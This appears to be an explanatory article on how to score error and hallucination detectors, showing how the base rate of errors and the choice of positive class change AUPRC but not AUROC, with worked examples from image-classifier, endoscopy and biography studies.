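# Evaluation metrics for error detectors that rank outputs by risk when errors are rare or common

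## How a ranking of outputs by risk is scored

An error detector scores each output of a machine-learning model, with higher scores for outputs that are more likely to be wrong. Sorting the outputs by score ranks them by risk, and people use the ranking to decide which outputs to check by hand, hold back or redo. Evaluation metrics for error detectors measure how well the ranking separates wrong outputs from right ones. Researchers use many such metrics, and the same ranking can do very well on one and poorly on another. Much of the difference comes from how common errors are in the set of outputs, which does not depend on the detector.

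One standard task is misclassification detection, which for an image classifier means telling wrong labels from right ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, used a very simple score for this. Most neural classifiers end in a softmax, a function that turns raw numbers into one probability per class. Hendrycks and Gimpel took the largest of these probabilities and treated a low value as a sign of error. This probability was a poor measure of confidence. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, wrong labels had an average probability of 80%. But ranking depends only on the order of the scores, and right labels tended to have higher probabilities than wrong ones.

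Hallucination detection is the same problem for text, where a hallucination is a fluent response that is false or unsupported by the evidence. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets that range from trivia questions to code and tool calls. Some detectors measure how low a probability the language model gave to its own words. Others draw five more responses to the same question and measure how much they agree, and others train a small classifier on the model's internal activations. All of them give each response a single number.

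Scoring a detector also requires a correctness label for every output. Image datasets come with labels. For OpenHalDet, the language model GPT-4o-mini compared each response with reference answers and marked it as correct, as a hallucination or as an abstention, and Li and colleagues then dropped the abstentions. The errors form the positive class, which the detector is supposed to find, and their share of all outputs is the base rate, written π. In OpenHalDet, π is therefore a share of the attempted answers, not of all the questions. Base rates vary widely. On the main dataset of *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026), 2.4% of tokens (the words or word pieces that a language model produces) begin a hallucinated passage. The five models in *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026) hallucinated in 44.1% to 76.5% of their answers.

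### Hits, false alarms and one small ranking

To turn scores into decisions, a user picks a threshold and flags every output that scores at or above it. Each output then falls into one of four groups. Flagged errors are true positives (TP) and flagged correct outputs are false positives (FP), or false alarms. Errors that slip through are false negatives (FN), and correct outputs left alone are true negatives (TN). Three ratios of these counts do most of the work:

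- true positive rate (TPR), or recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of all errors that the detector flags
- false positive rate (FPR) = FP / (FP + TN), the share of all correct outputs that it flags
- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged outputs that are errors

The true positive rate (TPR) is the fraction of errors that the detector flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the fraction of correct outputs that it flags. Adding more correct outputs of the same kind therefore changes neither rate. Precision is the fraction of flagged outputs that are errors, so it depends on how many errors and correct outputs there are. A threshold together with its TPR and FPR is called an operating point.

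Now take ten outputs, ranked from riskiest to safest, with errors at ranks 1, 3 and 7. The base rate is 0.30. Lowering the threshold by one output at a time gives ten operating points:

| Outputs flagged | Newly flagged output | TPR (recall) | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | error | 0.33 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | correct | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| 3 | error | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| 4 | correct | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
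| 5 | correct | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| 6 | correct | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| 7 | error | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 8 | correct | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| 9 | correct | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| 10 | correct | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

Plotting TPR against FPR gives the ROC curve (short for "receiver operating characteristic", a term from signal detection theory). Each error raises the curve by a third, and each correct output moves it to the right by a seventh. The area under the curve, or AUROC, equals the chance that a randomly chosen error scores higher than a randomly chosen correct output. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), a study of wrong tool calls by language models, defines it this way. The ten outputs contain 3 × 7 = 21 pairs of an error and a correct output. The error at rank 1 scores higher than all seven correct outputs, the one at rank 3 higher than six, and the one at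 rank 7 higher than three, so the AUROC is 16/21, or 0.76. This list has no ties, but a tied pair would count as one half. A random ranking gets 0.5 on average, and a perfect one gets 1.

The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall. The area under it, AUPRC, usually means average precision, which Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, write as

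AP = Σ (Rₘ − Rₘ₋₁) · Pₘ

where Pₘ and Rₘ are precision and recall at the m-th distinct score, counting down from the top. Recall only rises when the threshold passes an error, so without ties the sum is the mean of the precision at the rank of each error: (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/7) / 3 = 0.70. Software that joins the points with straight lines instead can give a quite different area. When Baygin and colleagues rounded one set of scores to seven distinct values, average precision was 0.230 and the straight-line area 0.412.

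Whether 0.70 is a good score depends on what a random ranking would get. A random ranking has an expected precision of π at every depth, so its average precision is about π in a large set, but it is higher in a small one. Baygin and colleagues give the extreme case of one positive and one negative, where the two possible orders score 1 and 0.5, for an average of 0.75 rather than 0.5. For three errors among ten outputs, the exact average is 0.45, so 0.70 is less impressive than a comparison with 0.30 would suggest. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports a larger test of random predictions, with 100 runs at each of many class ratios from 99:1 to 1:99. Mean AUROC stayed near 0.5 throughout, while AUPRC rose with the share of positives and could reach 0.90. However, AUROC varied so much between runs that a single run could score about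 0.75 by chance.

Reviewers seldom read a whole ranking. If they have time for k outputs, the relevant metrics are precision at k and recall at k, which are precision and recall when exactly the top k are flagged. For k = 3, both are 2/3 in the example. Lift is precision at k divided by the base rate, here 0.67 / 0.30 = 2.2, so a reviewer who follows the ranking finds errors 2.2 times as often as one who picks outputs at random. These metrics don't depend on the order of outputs below rank k. If the last error moved from rank 7 to rank 10, AUROC would drop to 0.62 and average precision to 0.66, but precision at 3 would not change.

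Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, describe a laboratory that can test only 100 of 100,000 antibodies. They suggest measuring the area under only the left end of the ROC curve, up to an FPR of 0.10. That is better than using the whole area. But if nearly all the candidates are negatives, an FPR of 0.10 means close to 10,000 false alarms, about a hundred times the number of antibodies the laboratory can test. Precision at 100 seems more direct here.

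Every metric so far depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score changes nothing. Ranking metrics therefore don't measure calibration, such as whether a score of 0.9 corresponds to a 90% chance of error. Where users accept outputs instead of flagging them, evaluators often plot the error rate of the accepted outputs against the share accepted and take the area under this risk-coverage curve.

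### From an operating point to precision

The link between the two curves is one line of arithmetic. Take a set of N outputs. It holds πN errors, of which the detector flags TPR · πN, and (1 − π)N correct outputs, of which it flags FPR · (1 − π)N. Precision is the first number of flags divided by the sum of both, and N cancels:

precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020), in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, get the same expression from Bayes' theorem, as the probability that an output is an error given that the detector flagged it. Equivalently, the odds that a flagged output is an error are the odds before flagging, π / (1 − π), times TPR / FPR.

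Consider a detector with a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.10, running on 10,000 outputs, once where 2% of them are errors and once where 20% are:

| | Base rate 2% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 200 | 2,000 |
| Correct outputs | 9,800 | 8,000 |
| True alarms | 160 | 1,600 |
| False alarms | 980 | 800 |
| All alarms | 1,140 | 2,400 |
| Precision | 14% | 67% |
| Lift | 7.0 | 3.3 |

Both columns use the same detector and threshold. When 2% of outputs are errors, reviewers check about six correct outputs for every error they find, but when 20% are errors, they find two errors for every false alarm. For the same operating point, Baygin and colleagues report a precision of 0.889 when half of all cases are positive and 0.008 when one in a thousand is.

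Lift, by contrast, rises as errors get rarer. The detector then improves more on random checking, even though most of its alarms are false. This is partly because precision cannot exceed 1, so lift cannot exceed 1/π, which is 5 at a base rate of 20% and 50 at 2%. As errors get rarer still, the lift at this operating point approaches TPR / FPR = 8. A lift of 7 at a 2% base rate is therefore near the maximum for this threshold but far below the 50 that a perfect detector would achieve.

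### Why accuracy misleads

Accuracy is the share of all outputs that the detector handles correctly, by flagging errors and leaving the rest alone. It equals π · TPR + (1 − π) · (1 − FPR), an average in which the larger class gets more weight. When errors are rare, a detector can therefore have high accuracy without flagging anything. At the 2% base rate, such a detector has an accuracy of 98%, compared with 89.8% for the detector above.

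Baygin and colleagues give a similar example with 100 positives among 10,000 cases. A screening model finds 80 of them but raises 495 false alarms, so its accuracy is 0.949, against 0.990 for a rule that always answers "negative". Balanced accuracy, the mean of TPR and 1 − FPR, reverses the order, with 0.875 for the model and 0.500 for the always-negative rule. Accuracy can also mislead when errors are common. For the endoscopy model that hallucinated in 76.5% of its answers, flagging every answer would be 76.5% accurate but would not help a doctor distinguish the hallucinated answers from the rest. Hendrycks and Gimpel gave this problem with accuracy as their reason for scoring detectors by AUROC, alongside AUPRC.

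### Comparing methods and predicting what users will see

Researchers want a metric to show which of several detectors ranks better, while someone about to use a detector wants to know what will appear in the review queue. These two questions are easy to confuse. Richardson and colleagues distinguish them by whether the answer depends on the base rate, since the ROC curve describes a classifier independently of the class balance, while the precision-recall curve describes the classifier on one particular dataset.

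The results of Hendrycks and Gimpel show what happens when a reader mixes these up. Their three image sets were MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (photographs in a hundred classes), and the classifiers made more errors on each than on the one before. All values are percentages:

| Dataset | Base rate of errors | AUROC | AUPRC, errors positive | AUPRC, correct outputs positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
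| MNIST | 1.7 | 97 | 48 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 93 | 43 | 100 |
| CIFAR-100 | 21 | 87 | 62 | 96 |

CIFAR-100 has the worst AUROC and the best AUPRC for errors. That AUPRC doesn't show that errors were easiest to find there, since a random ranking would already have scored 21. As the last column shows, treating correct outputs as the positive class raises the AUPRC from 62 to 96 with no change in the ranking, whereas the AUROC stays the same. An AUPRC therefore means little until its author names the positive class. Hendrycks and Gimpel named it and printed the chance levels next to their results.

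When all detectors rank the outputs of one model on one dataset, they share the same base rate of errors, so their AUPRCs can be compared fairly. This condition often fails in misclassification detection, because each new classifier makes its own errors. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) points out that a higher AUPRC may then come from better detection or from a classifier that makes more mistakes.

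One remedy is to divide AUPRC by the base rate, as *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* does to compare models with different error rates. The result can be read like a lift, and on the three image sets it is roughly 28, 9 and 3, which ranks MNIST first again. But this ratio also has a maximum of 1/π, which is about 59 for MNIST and under 5 for CIFAR-100, so it tends to favour whichever set has the rarest errors. This makes it unreliable for comparing two results, though it is still useful for interpreting one.

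Even on a single test set, which of two detectors is better may depend on the base rate. Brabec and colleagues show two classifiers whose order by AUPRC switches as positives become rarer. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares an ensemble of detectors for AI-generated images with a single detector, AIDE-PROGAN. The test results had suggested that the ensemble would be more useful in practice, but at a base rate of 1%, which the paper considers plausible for a general stream of content, its precision would be 0.128 and AIDE-PROGAN's 0.565. The ensemble's FPR was 9.4 times as high as AIDE-PROGAN's. The two precisions imply that its TPR was only about 6% higher, which helps very little at such a base rate.

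For people who will use the detector, Brabec and colleagues recommend measuring TPR and FPR on the test set and putting them into the formula for precision with the base rate expected in use. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, checked this on real data. Their detector looks for sudden moves in stock-index futures prices to find when official economic announcements were made, and official calendars show which of its hits are real. (The positives here are announcements, not errors, but the arithmetic is the same.) They ran it on three pools of candidate dates, of which 100%, 82% and 10.5% had real announcements, and precision was 1.00, 0.91 and 0.183 respectively. For the third pool, the formula gave 0.177, whereas averaging the precision from the first two pools would have given an estimate of 0.955.

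That agreement is somewhat closer than a user could expect in practice, because Huang and colleagues used the third pool's own TPR, which a user would not know in advance. The TPR had fallen from 0.90 in the first pool to about 0.66 in the third. With the first pool's TPR, the formula gives 0.23, which is about a quarter too high but still much closer than 0.955. The first pool also contained no negatives, so it could not be used to estimate the FPR, which largely determines precision when positives are rare.

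The reliability of such a forecast depends on how accurately the test set measures the two rates. Brabec and colleagues prove that, at any base rate, the uncertainty in precision is at most the larger of the relative margins of error of TPR and FPR. They therefore advise collecting enough examples of both classes rather than removing examples until the test set's base rate matches the real one. Small FPRs are hard to estimate. In a test set with 1,000 correct outputs, an FPR of 0.001 is a single false alarm, and one more would double the rate.

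## Hallucinations in endoscopy answers: reading AUPRC against its chance level

The image classifiers that Hendrycks and Gimpel tested were right most of the time, but vision-language models, which write answers to questions about images, can be wrong more than half the time on specialised medical images. With errors as the positive class, even a random ranking of such answers has a high AUPRC, so a reader who doesn't compare a detector's AUPRC with this chance level will overrate the detector.

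*A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy*, by Lawal, Oli and colleagues, tests nine hallucination detectors on the answers of five vision-language models to questions about endoscopy images, which doctors take with a camera inside the digestive tract. The images and reference answers come from the Gut-VLM dataset, introduced in *Hallucination-Aware Multimodal Benchmark for Gastrointestinal Image Analysis with Large Vision-Language Models* (Khanal, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2025). GPT-4o described the dataset's 1,816 images, and four gastroenterologists corrected the descriptions. Each image has 12 questions, on topics such as the number of polyps or signs of bleeding. Each model answered all 4,392 questions about the 366 test images.

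The detectors differ in how much access to the model they need:

- RadFlag and SelfCheckGPT-NLI need only text. They draw ten more answers to the same question and measure how well these agree with the first. Zhang, Sambara and colleagues (2024), in *RadFlag*, designed theirs for radiology reports.
- AvgProb, MaxProb, AvgEnt and MaxEnt use the probabilities that the model computed while writing. The first two take the average and the maximum of −log p over the tokens of the answer. The other two do the same with entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens.
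- Semantic entropy and VASE group the ten extra answers by meaning and measure how scattered the groups are. VASE also draws answers to slightly altered copies of the image.
- ReXTrust is a classifier that reads the model's internal activations. Lawal and colleagues trained it on up to 2,400 labelled answers per model, from the training images.

The correctness labels come from another model. Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, trained a language model to compare a radiology report with a reference report and count the findings that match and the clinically significant errors. The GREEN score is the number of matched findings divided by the sum of matched findings and significant errors, or 0 if nothing matches. Lawal and colleagues labelled every answer with a score below 1.0 as hallucinated, so one significant error was enough. (GREEN learned mostly from chest X-ray reports,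 and any mistakes it makes on endoscopy answers pass into the labels.)

A different labelling rule can give a different hallucination rate. Labelling with GREEN gave a rate of 74.0% for LLaVA-v1.6-7B, a general-purpose model without medical training. When Khanal and colleagues had ChatGPT compare a LLaVA-1.6-7B model's answers with the reference answers for the same test images, 49.26% were right, so about 51% were wrong. The two set-ups may differ in other ways, but the chance level of AUPRC depends on how strict the definition of an error is.

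### High areas from poor rankings

These are the results for three of the nine detectors. Each cell gives AUROC, then AUPRC, in per cent, with hallucinated answers as the positive class.

| Model | Hallucination rate (chance AUPRC) | RadFlag | SelfCheckGPT-NLI | ReXTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 76.5 | 37.03 / 73.05 | 50.12 / 77.09 | 92.99 / 97.17 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 74.0 | 45.64 / 72.12 | 55.47 / 80.59 | 79.91 / 92.21 |
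| MedGemma-27B | 61.1 | 54.66 / 61.76 | 56.24 / 60.33 | 90.39 / 92.50 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 57.3 | 47.10 / 56.92 | 76.30 / 76.28 | 90.46 / 90.71 |
| Lingshu-32B | 44.1 | 45.28 / 39.34 | 42.76 / 37.16 | 91.43 / 88.89 |

RadFlag's AUPRC of 73 on MedGemma-4B is below the 76.5 that a random ranking would get. The AUROC of 37 shows the problem more directly, since anything under 50 is worse than chance. Reversing the ranking would raise the AUROC to 63, which is better than every other detector on this model except ReXTrust. But a user without labels can't know that the ranking needs reversing, and on MedGemma-27B the same reversal would push RadFlag below chance.

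Across the five models, RadFlag's AUPRC ranges from 39 to 73 but never exceeds chance by a full point. Other detectors also score near chance. On MedGemma-4B, five of the nine detectors have an AUPRC of at least 73 but below 76.5.

A poor ranking can have such a high AUPRC because precision can't fall very far when most answers are wrong. MedGemma-4B gave about 3,360 hallucinated answers and 1,032 correct ones. Suppose a detector ranked them as badly as possible, with all the correct answers at the top. Precision would be close to zero at the first hallucinated answer, but every answer after it would also be hallucinated, so precision would rise to 50% by rank 2,064 and 76.5% by the end of the list. AUPRC averages precision over this whole rise.

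Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues (2012), in *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation*, worked out the area under the curve for this worst case:

minimum AUPRC = 1 + (1 − π) · ln(1 − π) / π

It depends only on the base rate π. For MedGemma-4B the minimum is about 56%, and for Lingshu-32B about 26%. An AUPRC of 50 is therefore impossible on the first model, however bad the detector, while on the second it is a little better than chance. (Boyd and colleagues propose rescaling the area so that the worst ranking gets 0 and the best gets 1.)

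To explain why a detector would rank answers backwards, Lawal and colleagues point to what they call confident confabulation, in which a model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer. Shown an image of the cecum, the pouch at the start of the large intestine, Lingshu-32B answered "Colon" in eight of ten samples. That answer is arguably imprecise rather than wrong, but GREEN marked it as an error. Because most of the samples agreed, SelfCheckGPT-NLI gave the answer a score of only 0.105, on a scale where 1 means that every sample contradicts it. At least 80% of the samples agreed for 20.4% of Lingshu-32B's hallucinated answers and 15.3% of MedGemma-4B's.

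This explains missed hallucinations, but it can't fully explain an AUROC of 37. An AUROC that low also requires correct answers to vary more from sample to sample than hallucinated ones do, and Lawal and colleagues give no agreement rates for correct answers.

### Comparing detectors and comparing models

On any one model, all nine detectors rank the same answers, so they share a base rate and their AUPRCs are directly comparable, as Lawal and colleagues note. On Lingshu-32B, MaxEnt and AvgEnt have almost the same AUROC, 74.70 and 74.63, but their AUPRCs are 62.02 and 74.83. Both have a base rate of 44.1%, so base rate cannot explain AvgEnt's 13-point lead. The lead probably comes from the top of the ranking, where precision affects the area most. Lawal and colleagues rank detectors by AUROC and so treat MaxEnt as ReXTrust's closest rival on this model, but AvgEnt looks like the better choice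 for a doctor with time to check only a few answers.

AUPRC values are not directly comparable between models, because each model gets a different share of the same questions wrong. For example, a detector with a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.50 on both models would have a precision of 84% on MedGemma-4B's answers and 56% on Lingshu-32B's. The difference in error rates affects precision in the same way at every other threshold, and AUPRC averages precision across thresholds.

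SelfCheckGPT-NLI is close to useless on LLaVA-v1.6-7B, where its AUROC is 55, and moderately good on LLaVA-Med-7B, where its AUROC is 76. Comparing AUPRC alone would wrongly make it look slightly better on LLaVA-v1.6-7B, where its AUPRC is 81, than on LLaVA-Med-7B, where it is 76. The AUPRC is higher on LLaVA-v1.6-7B because the chance level is higher there. It is 6.6 points above chance on that model and 19 points above chance on LLaVA-Med-7B.

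Even the strongest detector is affected. ReXTrust has its lowest AUROC by far on LLaVA-v1.6-7B, yet its lowest AUPRC is on Lingshu-32B, where its AUROC is the second highest of the five. Averaging over all nine detectors gives the same kind of reversal:

| Model | Hallucination rate | Mean AUROC | Mean AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 76.5 | 54 | 80 |
| Lingshu-32B | 44.1 | 64 | 58 |

Most of the detectors do little better than chance on MedGemma-4B's answers, and some do worse, although the last column makes hallucinations look much easier to detect there.

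Lawal and colleagues chose AUROC as their main metric because it is less sensitive to the hallucination rate. This makes it easier to compare results across models, but one model's mistakes may still be easier to spot than another's. ReXTrust is the only one of the nine detectors that learned from GREEN labels on the same dataset, so the results don't show how much of its lead comes from that training and how much from access to the model's activations.

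### Making the correct answers positive

Finding wrong answers takes no skill when three in four are wrong. Lawal and colleagues suggest running a detector at 80% recall, so that doctors see most of the hallucinations, and they expect ReXTrust to have acceptable precision there. On MedGemma-4B, flagging 80% of the answers at random would also reach 80% recall, with a precision of 76.5%. Finding the minority of answers that a doctor can trust is harder and perhaps more useful. To score a detector on that task, an evaluator treats correct answers as the positive class and ranks answers from lowest to highest risk.

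In the earlier list of ten outputs, with errors at ranks 1, 3 and 7, average precision was 0.70 with errors as the positive class, against 0.45 for a random order. If correct outputs are the positive class instead and the list is read from rank 10 up, precision at the seven correct outputs is 1, 1, 1, 4/5, 5/6, 6/7 and 7/9. The mean is 0.90, against 0.76 for a random order. Switching the positive class therefore raises average precision from 0.70 to 0.90 but shrinks the lead over chance from 0.25 to 0.13, even though the ranking is unchanged. AUROC is 0.76 either way, because the switch doesn't change which pairs of an error and a correct output are in the right order.

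For RadFlag on MedGemma-4B, the swap would lower the chance level from 76.5 to 23.5. Lawal and colleagues don't report the resulting AUPRC, but the AUROC of 37 limits it to about 48, well below the respectable-looking 73. Reaching that limit would require 37% of the correct answers to be at the safe end of the list and the other 63% at the risky end.

Hendrycks and Gimpel dealt with this in 2016 by reporting two areas, one with correct labels as the positives and one with errors as the positives, each beside its chance level. For correct labels, chance was already 98 on MNIST, 95 on CIFAR-10 and 79 on CIFAR-100, so their scores of 100, 100 and 96 are less impressive than they look. The areas for errors are much lower and more informative here, because they leave room for one detector to beat another.

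The same paper includes cases where most of the examples were positives. In one test, Hendrycks and Gimpel mixed handwritten digits with four times as many foreign images and used the classifier's highest probability to tell them apart. When the foreign images were the positives, the AUPRC was 98 against a chance level of 80. When the digits were the positives, it was 76 against 20. The AUROC was 91 in both cases. They also warned that a classifier that is always wrong gets the maximum AUPRC for error detection, because every flagged output is then an error, so they asked researchers to report the classifier's accuracy as well.

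AUPRC generally has more room above chance when the rarer class is treated as positive. Researchers who assume that errors are rarer may not check whether they are. *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) recommends AUPRC for medical data on the grounds that factual statements often far outnumber hallucinated ones, but hallucinated statements outnumbered factual ones for four of the five endoscopy models.

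### Biographies and competition mathematics

SelfCheckGPT, the method behind one of the endoscopy detectors, was also first tested on data in which most items were wrong. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, used GPT-3 to write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people. Annotators judged 761 of the 1,908 sentences entirely invented, 631 partly wrong and 516 accurate, so 73% were non-factual. The detector sampled 20 more passages on each subject and checked whether they supported or contradicted each sentence. The NLI version did this with a classifier trained to recognise contradictions.

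Manakul and colleagues reported the AUPRC for both classes, next to the score of a random ranking:

| Detector | Non-factual positive | Factual positive |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.96 | 27.04 |
| GPT-3 probabilities, average −log p | 83.21 | 53.97 |
| GPT-3 probabilities, maximum −log p | 87.51 | 50.46 |
| SelfCheckGPT-NLI | 92.50 | 66.08 |

SelfCheckGPT-NLI is 20 points above chance in the first column and 39 in the second. More surprisingly, the order of the two probability scores reverses. Scoring a sentence by its least likely token works better for finding non-factual sentences, while averaging over all tokens works better for finding factual ones. The base rate can't be the cause, because both columns use the same sentences and labels. The columns give most weight to opposite ends of the ranking, and a detector may be good at one end and mediocre at the other, so the choice of positive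 class can determine which detector scores higher.

Changing the definition of an error has a larger effect on the numbers. In a third test, Manakul and colleagues counted only entirely invented sentences as positive and left out passages made up solely of such sentences. SelfCheckGPT-NLI's AUPRC fell 47 points, from 92.50 to 45.17. They describe this task as more challenging, and it may be, but the chance level also fell 43 points, from 72.96 to 29.72. In *FactSelfCheck*, Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) report a best AUPRC of 92.45 on the GPT-3 biographies and 48.52 on a second dataset. Without the second dataset's chance level, readers can't tell from these scores where detection worked better.

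In *SelfCheckAgent*, Muhammed, Rabby and Auer (2025) applied the approach to an even more lopsided set, GPT-4o's answers to 998 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. They counted 861 of the answers (86.3%) as non-factual. One of their detectors had GPT-4o reason step by step about whether the sampled answers supported the original. With non-factual items as the positive class, its AUPRC was 94.14 on the biographies and 94.89 on the mathematics, and they write that it "excels" at detecting non-factual mathematics answers. With factual items as the positive class, its AUPRC fell from 74.95 on the biographies to 30.58 on the mathematics.

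The results table has no row for a random ranking, but its AUPRC can be calculated from the class counts. On the biographies, the detector was 21 points above chance for non-factual sentences and 48 for factual ones. On the mathematics, it was only 9 points above chance for non-factual answers and 17 for factual ones. The higher chance level on the mathematics hid this decline in the raw AUPRC for non-factual answers. SelfCheckGPT-NLI did even worse on the mathematics, scoring 87.64 against a chance level of 86.3 for non-factual answers and 17.45 against 13.7 for factual ones.

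Some researchers still report both areas. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) give AUROC and an AUPRC for each class in *STEP*, which tests ways of predicting whether a language model's multiple-choice answer is correct. For one model on Belebele, a reading-comprehension test, the probability of the chosen answer had an AUPRC of 90.88 with correct answers as the positive class and 11.76 with errors as the positive class. The AUROC was 54.69, only slightly above the chance level of 50.

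## One detector at three base rates: a simulation of AUROC and AUPRC

The endoscopy models differed in both their hallucination rates and the kinds of mistakes they made, so those results can't isolate the effect of the base rate. Richardson and colleagues isolated it with a simulation. They generated scores for 10,000 cases at a time, with 1, 9 or 99 negatives per positive. The negatives' scores followed a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The positives' scores followed the same distribution, shifted up by 0.5 for the worst of three classifiers, 1.0 for the middle one and 1.5 for the best. They ran each combination of classifier and ratio 1,000 times. If the positives are errors, the classifiers are three error detectors, each tested at base rates of 50%, 10% and 1%.

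For each classifier, the median AUROC was the same at all three base rates, while AUPRC dropped steeply as positives became rarer. Beam (2023), in *Resolving power*, gives formulas for both areas when scores are normally distributed. AUROC then depends only on the shift, whereas AUPRC also depends on the base rate. For the three classifiers, the formulas give these values:

| Classifier | AUROC at any base rate | AUPRC at 50% | AUPRC at 10% | AUPRC at 1% |
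|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Middle | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| Best | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.12 |

The best classifier has a lower AUPRC at a base rate of 1% than the worst one has at 10%. At any single base rate, though, AUROC and AUPRC rank the three classifiers in the same order.

A single measurement can be unreliable even when the median is constant. Beam drew repeated samples of 10,000 cases with only 100 positives, and the measured AUROC of a classifier with a true AUROC of 0.65 was between 0.60 and 0.70 in 95% of them. After conversion to the AUROC scale, AUPRC's 95% interval was typically about 10% wider than AUROC's, and about 30% wider for weak classifiers at a 1% base rate. AUPRC was more precise only for classifiers with an AUROC of 0.95, at base rates of 20% or less. On real hospital data, where 9% of patients were readmitted and the AUROC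 was 0.65, AUPRC's interval was 74% wider.

### Do ROC curves look too good when errors are rare?

Many researchers prefer AUPRC when positives are rare because they believe that AUROC overstates a classifier's performance in that case. Richardson and colleagues trace this belief to a remark by Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, that ROC curves "can present an overly optimistic view of an algorithm's performance" when one class is much larger than the other. Davis and Goadrich argue that when negatives are very numerous, a large change in the number of false positives barely changes the false positive rate. They illustrate this with two cancer detection algorithms whose ROC curves look nearly optimal but whose precision-recall curves leave a lot of room for improvement.

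In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) simulated classifiers on 1,000 positives with either 1,000 or 10,000 negatives. One point on an ROC curve had a TPR of 0.50 and an FPR of 0.16. That meant 500 true positives in both sets, but 160 false positives in the balanced set and 1,600 in the imbalanced one. Precision fell from about 75% to about 25%, while the ROC plot looked the same. Saito and Rehmsmeier call ROC plots of imbalanced data deceptive because viewers misread what a low FPR implies.

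They are right about the viewers. Richardson and colleagues give a similar example, in which a point on one simulated ROC curve has a precision of 0.87 when the ratio of positives to negatives is 1:9 and 0.39 when it is 1:99. Viewers can work out precision from the plot only if they know the base rate and do the arithmetic. The plot's scale also makes this difficult. For a precision of at least 50% at a 1% base rate, TPR must be at least 99 times FPR, so FPR can't exceed about 1%. Every threshold that a reviewer might accept therefore lies in roughly the leftmost hundredth of the plot.

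The best simulated classifier has an AUROC of 0.86 both when half of the cases are positive and when one in a hundred is, so imbalance doesn't inflate its AUROC. Saito and Rehmsmeier's AUROCs didn't change between the balanced and imbalanced sets either. The two groups agree on this result but interpret it differently. An AUROC of 0.86 is too optimistic only if someone reads it as a forecast of precision, which it isn't at any base rate. Richardson and colleagues therefore suggest a milder warning, that ROC and precision-recall curves may look very different when classes are imbalanced.

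There is a better reason to distrust AUROC when errors are rare, and both of the earlier papers contain it. The area covers the whole ranking, including depths that no reviewer will reach. Davis and Goadrich prove that if one ROC curve is never below another, the same holds for the two precision-recall curves, and vice versa. The two areas can then never rank the classifiers in opposite orders. But once curves cross, the areas may disagree badly. In an example with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives, one curve has an AUROC of 0.813 and an AUPRC of 0.514, and the other has 0.875 and 0.038. The curve with the lower AUROC has over half of the positives near the top of its ranking, so it is the one a reviewer would want. (McDermott and colleagues have since worked out how each area weights mistakes at different depths.)

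This also happens on real data. Saito and Rehmsmeier tested five tools that search genomes for microRNA genes, on a set with 111 real genes among 13,555 candidates. RNAmicro had the highest AUROC, 0.886, with an AUPRC of 0.054. MiRFinder had a lower AUROC, 0.772, but a higher AUPRC, 0.106.

### What has to stay the same

AUROC is independent of the base rate only if the distribution of scores within each class stays the same. Richardson and colleagues met this condition in their simulation by drawing every new negative from the same bell curve.

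The earlier list of ten outputs, with errors at ranks 1, 3 and 7, shows why the condition matters. Suppose an evaluator replaces each of its seven correct outputs with ten that have about the same score. AUROC stays at 0.76, but average precision drops from 0.70 to 0.41 because ten times as many false alarms precede the later errors. Suppose the evaluator instead adds 90 correct outputs to the original list, all scoring below everything else. AUROC rises to 0.98 because the three errors outrank all the added outputs. Average precision stays at 0.70, and a reviewer who starts at the top would find the errors at the same ranks as before.

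Richardson and colleagues tried both manipulations on predictions of which parts of an antibody bind to its target, where about 27% of the cases were positive. Adding or removing negatives at random left AUROC unchanged but changed AUPRC a lot. Adding copies of the lowest-scoring negative pushed AUROC towards 1 and left AUPRC unchanged. They argue that AUROC rises in such cases, as it should, because the task is easier, and that the imbalance itself has no effect. That seems right, but a reader who sees only the two published scores can't tell an easier task from a better detector.

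The results for the microRNA tools show that the choice of negatives can strongly affect AUROC. In a second test set, Saito and Rehmsmeier used artificial negatives, made by shuffling the letters of real microRNAs, and MiRFinder's AUROC was 0.992. With candidates from a real genome as negatives, it was 0.772. The base rate also fell from 6.9% to 0.8%, but a different base rate alone would not have changed AUROC.

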